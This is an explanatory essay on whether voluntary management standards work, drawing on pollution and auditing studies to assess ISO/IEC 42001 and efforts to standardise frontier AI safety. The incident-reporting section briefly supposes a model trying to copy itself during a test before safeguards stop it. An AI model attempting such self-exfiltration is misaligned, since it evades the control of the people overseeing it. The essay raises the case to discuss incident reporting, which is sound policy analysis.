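Companies choose whether to adopt a standard, so those that adopt it may already behave better than those that don't. Researchers call this problem selection. Suppose well-run factories each break pollution rules on 10 days a year and badly run ones on 40. If only the well-run factories get certified, each will have 30 fewer days of violations than an uncertified factory, even if the standard changed nothing.

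Selection can also hide a benefit. If the 80 badly run factories adopted the standard to repair their reputations, and it cut their days in violation to 30, they would still look worse than the 20 that never adopted it. Researchers try to correct for this by comparing similar companies or following the same company over time, but companies differ in ways that databases don't record, such as how much their managers care. Randomly assigning companies to adopt the standard would solve the problem, but few would let a researcher make that choice for them.

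A company may also write the required documents, pass its audit and carry on as before, which researchers call decoupling. This makes average effects hard to interpret. If half the certified factories spend 20 fewer days in violation and the other half change nothing, the average reduction is 10 days, the same as if every factory had improved by 10. Stricter audits might double the benefit in the first case but add little in the second.

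Economists expect adverse selection (poor performers join to disguise their record) and moral hazard (members make less effort once they have joined) when nobody checks on the members of a self-regulation scheme. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses both problems.

### ISO 14001 and air pollution

ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, requires a facility to review its practices, assign responsibilities and plan how to correct problems. It sets no limit on pollution, and a facility can keep its certificate without showing that it obeys the law more often. The standard could still help, for example by prompting a facility to examine its use of energy and materials (Ferrón Vílchez, 2016).

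Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, studied 3,709 US facilities subject to clean air rules, 151 of which had ISO 14001 certificates by the end of 2001. They measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 that each facility spent in violation. Because facilities choose whether to get certified, they first estimated how likely each one was to do so, given its size, emissions, past violations, inspections and surroundings. They then adjusted for that choice when estimating the effect of certification.

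Certification reduced the time in violation by about 7 percentage points, or 25 days a year. The margin of error runs from roughly 1 to 14 points, so the effect is probably real but could be small. Facilities with middling records were the most likely to join, so those that joined were not simply the best performers.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the adjustment. Potoski and Prakash also report that certified facilities spent an average of 11.4% of the time in violation, compared with 12.5% for the others, a gap of only about one percentage point. Those averages conflict with the average for all 3,709 facilities, which was also 11.4%. That is impossible if the uncertified 96% averaged 12.5%. They got similar results with several other statistical methods, but they could not tell which other voluntary programmes the facilities had joined, and those programmes may explain some of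 the effect.

US clean air rules mostly specify equipment and record-keeping, so a facility can obey them without polluting less. In *Covenants with weak swords* (2005), Potoski and Prakash therefore also looked at emissions. Among more than 3,000 facilities, certified ones reduced their pollution more than uncertified ones.

Other research on ISO 14001 has had mixed results, and decoupling may be one reason. In a study published in 2011, researchers found no significant difference in environmental performance between certified and uncertified facilities overall, so the certificate alone was a poor guide to performance. Certified facilities that had implemented the standard thoroughly did better than uncertified ones, but those that had implemented it poorly did not. The thorough facilities may have had better managers to begin with, so this doesn't prove that the standard caused their better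 performance.

### ISO 9001 and workplace injuries

A standard can also affect things it wasn't written for. ISO 9001, the quality management standard, is about meeting customers' requirements, but a company that documents how it does each job might also make the work safer, or make it more repetitive and more dangerous. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) tested this with a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California.

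Companies that adopted ISO 9001 were more likely to survive than similar companies that didn't, and the survivors' sales, employment and wages grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. Comparing similar companies reduces selection bias but doesn't eliminate it, since a company may adopt the standard because it expects to grow. If the results are right, the standard helped adopters' business more than their workers' safety.

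### A code with no outside checks

In October 1989 the US Chemical Manufacturers Association launched a programme called Responsible Care. The industry's reputation had suffered badly, above all from the 1984 disaster in Bhopal, India, where an accident at a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people. Responsible Care's codes worked like a process standard, though they were not a standard in the narrow sense because they came from a trade association. They contained more than 100 management practices, which every member of the association had to adopt.

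Companies set their own targets. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a member could meet the requirement to reduce waste by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress each year, and no outsider had to verify the assessment. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

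King and Lenox studied 3,606 chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996, using the reports that US factories must file on their releases of toxic chemicals. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of product.

Dirtier companies were more likely to belong to the Responsible Care programme. Between 1990 and 1996, members improved more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 a year on a scale where 1 is roughly the typical spread in emissions among comparable facilities. When King and Lenox compared each company only with its own record, the difference was no longer statistically significant. There is therefore stronger evidence that the programme failed to help than that it did harm.

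The study also compared the years before and after the programme began. Non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rose by only about 2. This may be because Responsible Care drew public attention to non-members. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier, or they may already have made the easiest cuts.

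The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by almost half over the period. Without a comparison group, an observer could easily have credited Responsible Care with the improvement.

By 2002 the association had replaced the programme's codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme that outsiders would verify, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King cites a federal government report that credited his and Lenox's research with a direct role in the reform.

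### When the auditor works for the company

Outside verification has its own weakness, because the company usually chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who reports too many problems may lose the client. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which describes an experiment in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India.

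Gujarat required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who were supposed to measure air and water pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind in the experiment. Some auditors probably did not take all the measurements they reported.

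The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left about half of them under the old system, and made four changes for the other half, chosen at random:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning.
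- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits wrongly reported that a plant was within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, perhaps because a very clean result would have looked suspicious. The four changes cut these false passes by 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

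Pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. Those plants risked the most from an honest report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit and could have a plant's electricity cut off.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so they can't tell from the experiment how much each one contributed. They have separate, weaker evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped. The auditors in Gujarat were also checking compliance with legal limits, not a voluntary standard, and they measured pollution directly, whereas an ISO 14001 auditor mainly examines how a facility manages its pollution.

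### What the more effective schemes share

Responsible Care lacked both outside checks and real penalties. ISO 14001 had outside audits, and regulators also inspected the facilities and could punish violations, certified or not. Gujarat had outside audits and severe penalties from the start, but the penalties did little good until the auditors had a reason to tell the truth. Outside checks therefore seem to need both honest auditors and someone who will act on what they find.

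The US nuclear industry fits this pattern. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, its operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect each other's plants. According to King and Lenox, the institute twice passed its findings about a plant to the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. In the Tuck article, King likewise finds that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and often use third parties to check compliance.

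This comparison is less certain than the individual results. Chemical companies, nuclear operators and textile plants differ in many ways, and only the Gujarat study used random assignment. Potoski and Prakash doubt that ISO 14001 would work as well where the law is weak, and do not present it as a substitute for regulation.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

The AI management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, has the same basic design as ISO 14001 and ISO 9001. It tells a company to set up a system for making decisions and leaves most of the decisions to the company:

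| Subject | What the company must do | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Define which activities the system covers | Which products or departments to include |
| Risk | Assess the risks of its AI and deal with them | How much risk to accept |
| Effects on people | Assess possible consequences for individuals and society | How to weigh them against other goals |
| Safeguards | Compare its own with a list of 38 and justify any it leaves out | Which ones to use, and how |
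| Monitoring | Measure results, carry out internal audits and have senior managers review them | What to measure, and what counts as good enough |

These duties have some value, because a company that has to name the person responsible for a risk is less likely to overlook it, and an auditor can ask that person what they did. But the standard lets companies set their own targets, which King and Lenox criticised in Responsible Care. The main difference from Responsible Care is that a company that wants a certificate has to let an outsider check its work.

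### What a certificate says about a model

A certificate means an auditor examined how a company manages AI and found that it met the standard. As the think tank CEPA explains, it doesn't guarantee that ChatGPT gives accurate answers, that nobody can misuse Claude or that Gemini is free of bias. The auditor mainly reads records and interviews staff, and does not have to test a model.

A certificate may also cover only part of a company. CEPA reports that Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, obtained certificates for parts of their AI operations. Customers would need to read a certificate's scope to find out whether it includes the product they are buying, and they may learn nothing from a cloud service's certificate about how the same company trains its models.

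Standards bodies have tried to make these audits more reliable. ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025) sets extra requirements for organisations that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001, meant to make them competent and consistent. National accreditation bodies check the certifiers. The British body accredited BSI as its first certifier for this standard in January 2026.

Gujarat's experience suggests that such rules may not be enough. Audit teams there also had to meet technical requirements, and the regulator recertified them every two years. An audit firm could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports. Auditors still hid a violation in nearly three in ten audits. Companies that want an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate choose and pay their certifier, so certifiers face the same conflict of interest, though the Gujarat results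 don't show how often AI certifiers give in to it.

### Who holds the certificates

Besides AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, CEPA lists OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as certified. Synthesia, a London company that makes AI video software, told CEPA that standards had given it a structure for managing risk. Some certified companies mainly advise others. KPMG Canada (2026), a consultancy, said its own certification had given it experience to share with clients facing the same questions.

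These names show who wants a certificate but not how many companies have one. Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) gives certificate totals for 16 management standards, and ISO/IEC 42001, then about a year old, is not among them. The totals for older standards show how far it could spread:

| Standard | Subject | Certificates in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 9001 | Quality | 1,474,118 |
| ISO 14001 | Environment | 676,232 |
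| ISO/IEC 27001 | Information security | 96,709 |

AI standards have many potential adopters, since one in five businesses in the European Union used AI in 2025, according to *ISO/IEC 42001*, an introduction by the Estonian standards body EVS.

Wider uptake would make the certificate less useful for telling companies apart. Potoski and Prakash argue that membership of any voluntary programme stops singling out the better companies once everyone has joined. This may already be happening among leading AI developers. A bank choosing between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google learns little from their certificates, because all three hold one.

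### From factories to software

Evidence about pollution and injuries can't settle whether ISO/IEC 42001 makes AI products safer. The lesson about auditors probably applies to AI, because it depends on who hires and pays them rather than on what they inspect, but other lessons are harder to transfer.

One reason is that AI products can change much faster than auditors check them. A factory may use the same equipment for years, so an annual audit can give a fair picture of it. An AI company that updates its product every month releases about 12 versions between annual audits. The auditor can examine the records for a few of these versions, but only after people have used them. The certificate stays valid throughout, even if a new version behaves quite differently from the last.

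Measuring the results is also harder. King and Lenox could study Responsible Care only because US law made factories report their releases of named chemicals, and they warned that similar research would be almost impossible in many industries. A count of AI incidents is a poor substitute because it depends on how hard a company looks for them. If certification made a company look harder, the company might report more incidents than a careless rival and appear less safe.

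There are far too few frontier AI developers for an analysis like Potoski and Prakash's, especially if nearly all of them are certified. That study's sample included 151 certified facilities, and its estimate still had a wide margin of error.

Researchers could learn more from the many ordinary businesses that build or use AI. For example, they could compare companies that have just received a certificate with companies that have applied and are waiting for an audit. Both groups chose to adopt the standard, so selection bias would be less of a problem. Outside testers could run the same checks on both groups' products, so researchers would not have to rely on the companies' own reports.

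Random checks on auditors could be cheaper and more conclusive for AI than for factories, at least where auditors test the product. In Gujarat, the typical repeat measurement took place 10 days after the audit, by which time a plant's pollution could have changed. With AI, a second tester can run the same test on an exact copy of the model, even months later, if the developer has kept that version and allows access to it. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't require auditors to test the product, so such checks would need a separate standard for the tests.

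## Whether the safety of frontier AI can be standardised

ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company manages AI. A standard for making the models themselves safer would have to be more specific, and the committee writing it would have less science to draw on. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists unresolved questions about frontier AI at each stage of risk management. Some are unresolved because experts lack the science to agree. Others arise because AI companies' safety practices conflict with established risk management, or because companies don't do well what experts agree they should do. Standards can help soonest where experts already agree, because the committee only has to write down what they accept.

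### What a committee could write now

Standardising vocabulary depends more on agreement than on science. A draft amendment to SC 42's vocabulary, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025), defines a "generative AI system" as one that aims to generate new content. It defines "generative AI" as the research and development of such systems, so a legislature that wanted to regulate chatbots would need to use the term "generative AI system".

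"Frontier" is harder to define. Fort uses it for highly capable models that could have dangerous abilities, which leaves room for dispute over which models qualify. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a paper addressed to a leading machine learning conference, accepts either of two tests, one of which is whether training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, the figure in the EU AI Act. Anyone with the developer's records can apply that test, but the number of calculations is only a rough guide to danger.

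Management processes are also fairly settled, because other dangerous industries have used them for decades. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models makes developers assign four responsibilities for serious risks: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. One manager might own the risk of model theft, while another checks that the precautions work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) compares these duties with best practice in other safety-critical industries and turns them into a checklist.

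A formal American standard is also under way. In June 2026 INCITS, an ANSI-accredited standards developer, invited people to help write INCITS 594, a framework for managing the risks unique to frontier AI. According to ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the framework will cover every stage of risk management, and the head of the Frontier Model Forum supports it.

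Reporting formats need little new science either. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides for a May workshop, distinguishes incident reporting, a formal notice to a government body, from the continuing exchange of safety information among developers, researchers and others. A standard form could record the model's version, what happened and how the developer responded. People are more likely to disagree about which events to report. If a model tries to copy itself during a test and the safeguards stop it, one developer might report an incident while another records a successful test.

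Developers also publish claims that a model is safe enough to release. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* lists five types of claim and the materials outsiders would need to evaluate each one. A standards committee could adopt such a list without deciding which models are safe.

Test methods are less settled. IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026) describes a proposed standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, on benchmarking and red teaming for generative AI, which SC 42 considered in April 2026. w.media's *Singapore proposes new AI testing standard* (2026) reports that the proposal builds on testing kits Singapore had already developed. Another proposal, ISO/IEC NP 26200, would cover the evaluation of large language models, which most chatbots use. But its scope, as listed by ISS, excludes proprietary models, so it would leave out ChatGPT,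 Claude and Gemini.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten's review of treaty proposals, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), calls the evaluation of AI models an immature science. Small changes to the wording of a question can change a model's score, and nobody can list every dangerous ability in advance. The review quotes the British government's AI safety institute, which said in 2024 that its tests could not certify a system as safe.

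Scholefield and colleagues also discuss an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti. A model that can't answer questions about biology probably can't help anyone make a biological weapon, but one that answers them well may still not help an amateur much in a laboratory. Righetti suggests working backwards from a test that would convince policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a weapon with a model's help. Few organisations could run such a trial for every release. A standard could meanwhile specify how testers record their questions, the number of attempts and the tools the model had, so that others can repeat the test.

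Thresholds that trigger safeguards are the least settled. Ziosi and colleagues compare AI with aviation, where US rules require that a failure preventing safe flight and landing happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. AI companies mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, without estimating how likely it is to cause harm. Two models might answer questions about viruses equally well, but their risks differ if only approved laboratories can use one and anyone can download the other.

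Companies also measure risk against different baselines, such as a rival's model or their own previous one. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes the choice of baseline as an open question. If a rule let developers release any model up to 10% riskier than the riskiest one on the market, ten successive releases could all comply and still raise the risk to 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times its starting level.

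### Roberts and Ziosi's interviews

Even when experts agree on a practice, a formal standards body may be the wrong place to write it down. Roberts and Ziosi studied this problem in the case of fairness in large language models. They interviewed 50 AI standards experts, deliberately including people who write standards at formal bodies, work for competing consortia, or use standards in companies and governments. They wanted the users' views because people who write standards have an interest in writing more of them. One interviewee said that to some of these people "everything looks like a nail that needs to be hammered by the ISO".

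The interviewees generally thought that international standards could help make language models fairer, and that governments and industry respect the bodies that write these standards. But they described four obstacles.

Companies had begun to use ISO/IEC 42001 but had adopted few other international AI standards. Consortia and government institutes also publish documents on the same subjects, and interviewees felt overwhelmed by the choice. Certification might encourage adoption, but a certificate for a language model could lose its value as soon as the developer changed the model.

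Values were another obstacle, because standards committees expect people to justify disagreements on technical grounds. That is easier to do for the strength of a cable than for the fairness of a chatbot. Laws also differ between countries. One interviewee said it would be illegal in Britain to use a system that followed a standard based on the American four-fifths rule.

Many countries belonged to SC 42, but participation was uneven. One interviewee said that large technology companies pay people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Another thought newcomers needed more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Some leading AI developers, including OpenAI, were largely absent. They had no tradition of standards work and little need for it, since their models function without an international standard.

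Finally, the committees were slow. An ISO standard takes 18, 24 or 36 months. ISO has faster procedures, but interviewees thought these were still too slow for AI and gave companies more chance to control the result. Efforts to include more people also caused delays, because newcomers reopened questions that the group had nearly settled.

Roberts and Ziosi considered letting newer organisations replace the formal bodies, as the Internet Engineering Task Force did when ISO tried to standardise the internet. They rejected this because internet standards are interoperability standards, while most AI standards are externality standards, which companies have less reason to write well without outside pressure. Formal bodies also already have ties with governments and systems for certification. Speeding them up would weaken the consensus that gives their work authority, and they would probably still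 be slower than everyone else.

They therefore propose that formal bodies cover "trailing-edge" problems, which experts already understand well, mostly through standards for processes and management. Faster organisations would write the detailed specifications for "leading-edge" problems. For example, an ISO standard could require developers to test for certain harms, and MLCommons could supply the test. This would need closer cooperation than exists now, as they found only weak ties between the formal bodies and government AI safety institutes.

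The researchers did not intend fairness to represent every AI problem, and catastrophic risk may be easier to standardise in some ways and harder in others. Countries disagree about what is fair much more than about whether chatbots should help terrorists, so conflicts over values may be milder for weapons tests. But scientists have studied algorithmic bias for decades and know far less about how to test whether people could lose control of a model. A good weapons test may also contain dangerous information, which would make it less safe to publish than a fairness test. The proposal seems at least as suitable for catastrophic risks as for fairness, though more because the science is immature than because countries disagree over values. The study doesn't report how many interviewees held each view, so it is better for identifying obstacles than for ranking them.

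### The timing problem

Scores on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning on unfamiliar puzzles, suggest how fast a threshold can go out of date. In May 2025, Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that OpenAI's o3 model scored 3%. That December, OpenAI reported 54.2% for GPT-5.2 Pro.

Suppose a committee had started work in May 2025 on a standard that required extra safeguards for any model scoring above 20%. No frontier model came close at the time, so the threshold would have seemed a sensible early warning. On ISO's usual schedules, the standard would come out between November 2026 and May 2028. A frontier model had already passed 20% by December 2025. The committee could raise the threshold while drafting, but it would have to guess how capable models would be when the standard came out. Fort notes that committees typically revise standards every five years, though they can start sooner,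 so a bad guess could last into the 2030s.

ARC-AGI-2 does not measure danger. A threshold can be valid even if every new model exceeds it. If a score above 20% meant that a model could help someone make a weapon, every frontier model would need the safeguards, and the standard would be working as intended. But a committee might pick a score mainly because it separates the best models from the rest. Once all the leading models pass it, regulators can no longer use that score to decide which ones need more attention.

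A model may also score higher when testers give it better tools, clearer instructions or more attempts. Fixing this setup makes models easier to compare, but a criminal would use whatever setup worked best. A safety standard that fixed the setup in 2026 could therefore underestimate what people can do with a model in 2028.

Thresholds based on computing power can also miss dangerous models. As training methods improve, developers need fewer calculations to produce an equally capable model. If the number halved every year, a model that took 10²⁵ calculations today would take 1.25 × 10²⁴ three years later. It would fall below the EU's threshold but be just as dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues cite researchers who want regulators to review such thresholds as often as every couple of months, which no ISO committee could do. The treaty proposals in their review also differ on the starting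 threshold, from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations, a ten-thousandfold difference.

Process rules go out of date more slowly because they don't depend on a particular score. A standard could require a developer to choose its thresholds before testing, use current test methods, and have someone outside the development team review the results. A developer could have followed those rules in May 2025 and still follow them in 2028 with different tests. However, each developer would decide how much risk is too much, as it does under ISO/IEC 42001.

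Process rules can still go out of date. A rule that developers must test a model before release assumes that the danger begins with release. The UK's AI Security Institute warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, while developers are still building the model. A company could therefore follow the testing rule and still miss these earlier risks.

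### Faster substitutes

Several organisations already publish documents that serve some of the purposes of a standard and take less time to write. The most important is probably the EU's code of practice. The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, long before any harmonised standard could be ready. Independent experts led the drafting, nearly 1,000 participants contributed, and the final text came out in July 2025 after about ten months. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

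Developers must meet the duties behind the code whether or not they sign it. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, while other developers have to show this another way. LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings* reports that the European Commission has also consulted on rules for obtaining access to models, including their source code. Such access would help the Commission check what signatories tell it.

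The code is weaker than a harmonised standard in that it does not give general-purpose models that follow it a presumption of conformity. Article 40 of the Act, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, would give that presumption to models that followed a cited standard. Bertuzzi (2025) reports that the Commission chose to test the code before starting on standards, and that companies may lack legal certainty until at least 2030. Roberts and Ziosi recommend a similar order, in which a quickly produced document comes first and a formal standard follows after some experience of using that document.

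Company safety frameworks are quicker still, since a company can rewrite its own at any time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Each of the frameworks it originally studied used capability thresholds, such as for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, collects criticisms that companies' early safety frameworks were often vague and hard for outsiders to check. OpenAI's first framework, for example, referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" with dangerous weapons, and reasonable people could disagree about when a model had provided it. Pistillo wants standards bodies to write a common list of the simpler abilities that come before the dangerous ones. The Frontier Model Forum would start the work because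 it can move faster. If companies referred to the same list, outsiders could compare their frameworks.

The Frontier Model Forum's documents mostly describe what its members do. Its *Frontier Capability Assessments* calls itself a snapshot of current practice in a fast-moving science. That is useful to an engineer designing a test, but developers' current practice may be less cautious than the public would want.

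MLCommons includes academics as well as companies. Its AILuminate benchmark grades chatbots partly by comparing their share of unsafe answers with that of reference models. MLCommons keeps some of the questions secret so that developers can't train their models on them. This makes the results more trustworthy but prevents outsiders from inspecting the whole test, a conflict that any published testing standard would also face.

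Government safety institutes have technical staff and a public purpose. The British institute offers other evaluators a guide to its testing system and open-source code for parts of that system. It aims to help establish best practice that could later inform formal standards, but doesn't seek to impose requirements on developers. Fort rates cooperation among institutes in like-minded countries high for speed and expertise but low for legitimacy, because most of the world has no part in it. She gives the opposite ratings to a forum as broad as SC 42.

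| Document | Speed | Openness | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal standard | 18 to 36 months at ISO | National bodies vote, but working drafts are usually confidential | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it |
| EU code of practice | About 10 months | Nearly 1,000 participants, and free to read | Signatories can use it to show compliance with the AI Act |
| Company safety framework | The company decides | Free to read, but outsiders have no vote | The company's own promise, which some state laws can enforce |
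| Frontier Model Forum report | No formal vote between countries | Member companies decide what to publish | None of its own |
| MLCommons benchmark | No formal vote between countries | Companies and academics take part, and some questions are secret | None of its own |
| Safety institute guidance | The institute decides | Often free, but government staff control the text | None unless a government adopts it |

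Formal bodies are less open than their voting rules suggest. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that all of JTC 21's unfinished projects are confidential, so outsiders normally can't see a draft until the public enquiry.

OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hope to launch it by early 2027. According to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), it would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within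 the Trump administration.

The companies' model for the new authority is FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA is a private organisation, but federal law requires most brokers to join an organisation of this kind, and a government agency oversees its rules. A broker that FINRA expels can lose its business. An AI developer that disliked a ruling from the new authority could leave, unless a law or its customers made membership necessary. The companies have not yet explained what enforcement powers the authority would have. Without any, it would resemble the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme more than FINRA.

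### Whether to wait for better science

An early standard can make weak practice harder to improve. Suppose an international standard published in 2027 requires two weeks of testing before release, and researchers discover a year later that testers often need six weeks to find a dangerous ability. Companies that had planned their releases around two weeks would have a reason to oppose a change, and many of them sit on the national committees that vote on it. A developer facing a lawsuit could point to the standard as evidence that two weeks was reasonable. A government that required six weeks might face a trade complaint for departing from the standard, if its rule covered a product.

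But lawmakers who want to act now have little to cite. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers can justify claims of safety, notes that car makers have ISO 26262 while frontier AI lacks relevant standards. Governments may intervene before a standard exists. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". Even a mediocre standard would give people a text to criticise, whereas developers can't prepare for criteria they haven't seen, and the public can't judge whether those criteria are too strict or too lenient.

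This is a good reason to publish vocabulary, reporting formats and process rules soon, because they are useful without a settled science of testing, but a weaker reason to publish thresholds. A law could cite a process standard and let a regulator set the thresholds, with advice from a safety institute and a duty to review them every few months. The regulator might get them wrong too, but it could correct them without waiting for dozens of countries to vote, and an elected government would be responsible for the choice.

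Careful wording could keep a standard from going out of date quickly. A committee could require developers to keep testing a model until testers had gone two weeks without finding a new dangerous ability, rather than requiring two weeks of testing in total. Testing would then take longer as models became harder to understand, without any change to the text. A company could still finish early by hiring bad testers, so the standard would also need to specify who was qualified to test.

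## What AI safety advocates can do with standards, and the case against

Somebody has to propose wording like this to a committee and defend it there. Cihon argued in 2019 that people who worry about advanced AI should do this work themselves. O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung repeated the call in 2022 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where many AI safety researchers discuss ideas. Both arguments can now be compared with what has happened since.

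### Cihon's recommendations and their record

Cihon argued that existing standards bodies can spread rules worldwide, but that companies would neglect safety in research unless somebody pushed for it. He also advised starting early, because he expected AI standards to become more political over time, as mobile network standards had with each generation up to 5G.

Drawing on Büthe and Mattli, he listed four things a group needs to influence a committee: technical expertise, money, timely information and knowledge of how the institution works. AI researchers had the expertise and money but lacked the information and institutional knowledge.

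He therefore advised leading AI laboratories to learn how standards bodies work, by hiring people or through partners. In 2019, Google and Microsoft were the only leading AI organisations on the American committee that feeds into SC 42, and none sat on the British one. Exactly who takes part now is hard to establish, because neither SC 42 nor JTC 21 publishes its experts' employers. Microsoft has been active in both, while Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees described OpenAI as largely absent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now plan to write standards for frontier AI in a body of their own.

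Cihon also advised researchers to join committees, and suggested that the Partnership on AI, a non-profit founded by AI companies, become a liaison. ISO now lists it as a liaison to SC 42, though the listing doesn't show how active it is.

He called for more research on what to standardise, and sketched two examples. One was a checklist that researchers would complete before starting a project, recording what the system should do, how they had made it robust and how they would check it. For high-risk projects, this could grow into certification, with outsiders monitoring the use of large amounts of computing power. The other was a common way to measure what AI systems can do, which later safety standards or treaties could use. SC 42's proposed standard on benchmarking and red teaming comes close to this second idea. Developers' safety frameworks are the nearest thing to the checklist, but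 each company writes its own.

Finally, Cihon wanted international standards to change researchers' habits. He suggested that if software asked researchers about safety risks before letting them train a model, they would get used to thinking about those risks. The EU's code of practice, which took ten months to write, now has a similar aim. According to the European Commission, signatories must promote a "healthy risk culture" and give the people responsible for risk enough staff, money, information and computing power.

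His forecast about politics was right, as the American goal of "dominance" in AI standards shows. It is harder to judge whether an early start would have helped, because O'Keefe and colleagues thought in 2022 that people concerned about the most advanced AI were still underrepresented in standards bodies.

### Writing safety practices down before regulators need them

O'Keefe and colleagues were concerned with transformative AI, meaning AI that could change society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Their initial plan was to find measures that make catastrophic failures less likely, then make sure that frontier developers adopt them.

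Their argument has three premises. Lawmakers often cite standards that private bodies have already written instead of inventing technical requirements themselves. Those bodies mostly work from practices that industry experts have already tried and agreed on. It takes years to build an organisation that can turn such practices into a respected text. If nobody does this in time, regulators may overlook a good safety practice because no recognised document describes it.

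They presented this as a description of how regulation works, especially in the United States, and did not claim it was the best way. They listed industry capture, slowness and weak democratic control among its faults. But they thought standards could be useful even without a law behind them. A clear standard spares a new developer from having to work out a practice from scratch. US antitrust law also gives some protection to genuine standard-setting, so rival laboratories can discuss safety as part of that work with less legal risk.

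Events have confirmed part of the argument. The EU's rules for high-risk AI depend on standards, and Illinois will require audits from 2028 although auditors have no recognised standard for frontier safety. But when the EU needed detailed rules for general-purpose models, it commissioned a code of practice because that was faster than waiting for a standards body. This supports the advice to identify and refine safety practices early more than the advice to do so through formal standards bodies.

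O'Keefe and colleagues also suggested creating a new standards body if the existing ones proved inadequate. It would focus on safety, publish its standards for free, update them very quickly and state how much each one reduces the worst risks. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI would be a new body of this kind. However, three of the companies it would govern are designing it, and industry capture was the first fault O'Keefe and colleagues listed.

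A comment under the post, evidently by Cihon because it mentions "my initial report", points out that standards mostly spread good practice from the leading developers to everyone else. They raise the minimum but rarely change what the leaders do, so using them to solve new safety problems at the frontier would be unusual.

### Ways to take part

Advocates can choose among several routes, which differ greatly in what they demand:

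| Route | Cost | Time | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join a national committee | Several hundred to several thousand dollars a year in the US in 2019, plus any travel | Several hours a week, often for years | A say in the country's vote, and a chance to join a working group |
| Comment in a European public enquiry | Little besides time | A few days, before a fixed deadline | The committee considers the comment, but its author may not be there to defend it |
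| Become a liaison | Staff to follow the work | An application and a vote, then continuing work | Can help write standards but can't vote |
| Write a specification outside and submit it | The authors' pay | As long as the drafting takes, then a vote | Control of the first text, which countries can still reject |
| Comment on a NIST zero draft | Little besides time | A few days | Early influence, but others can change the text later |
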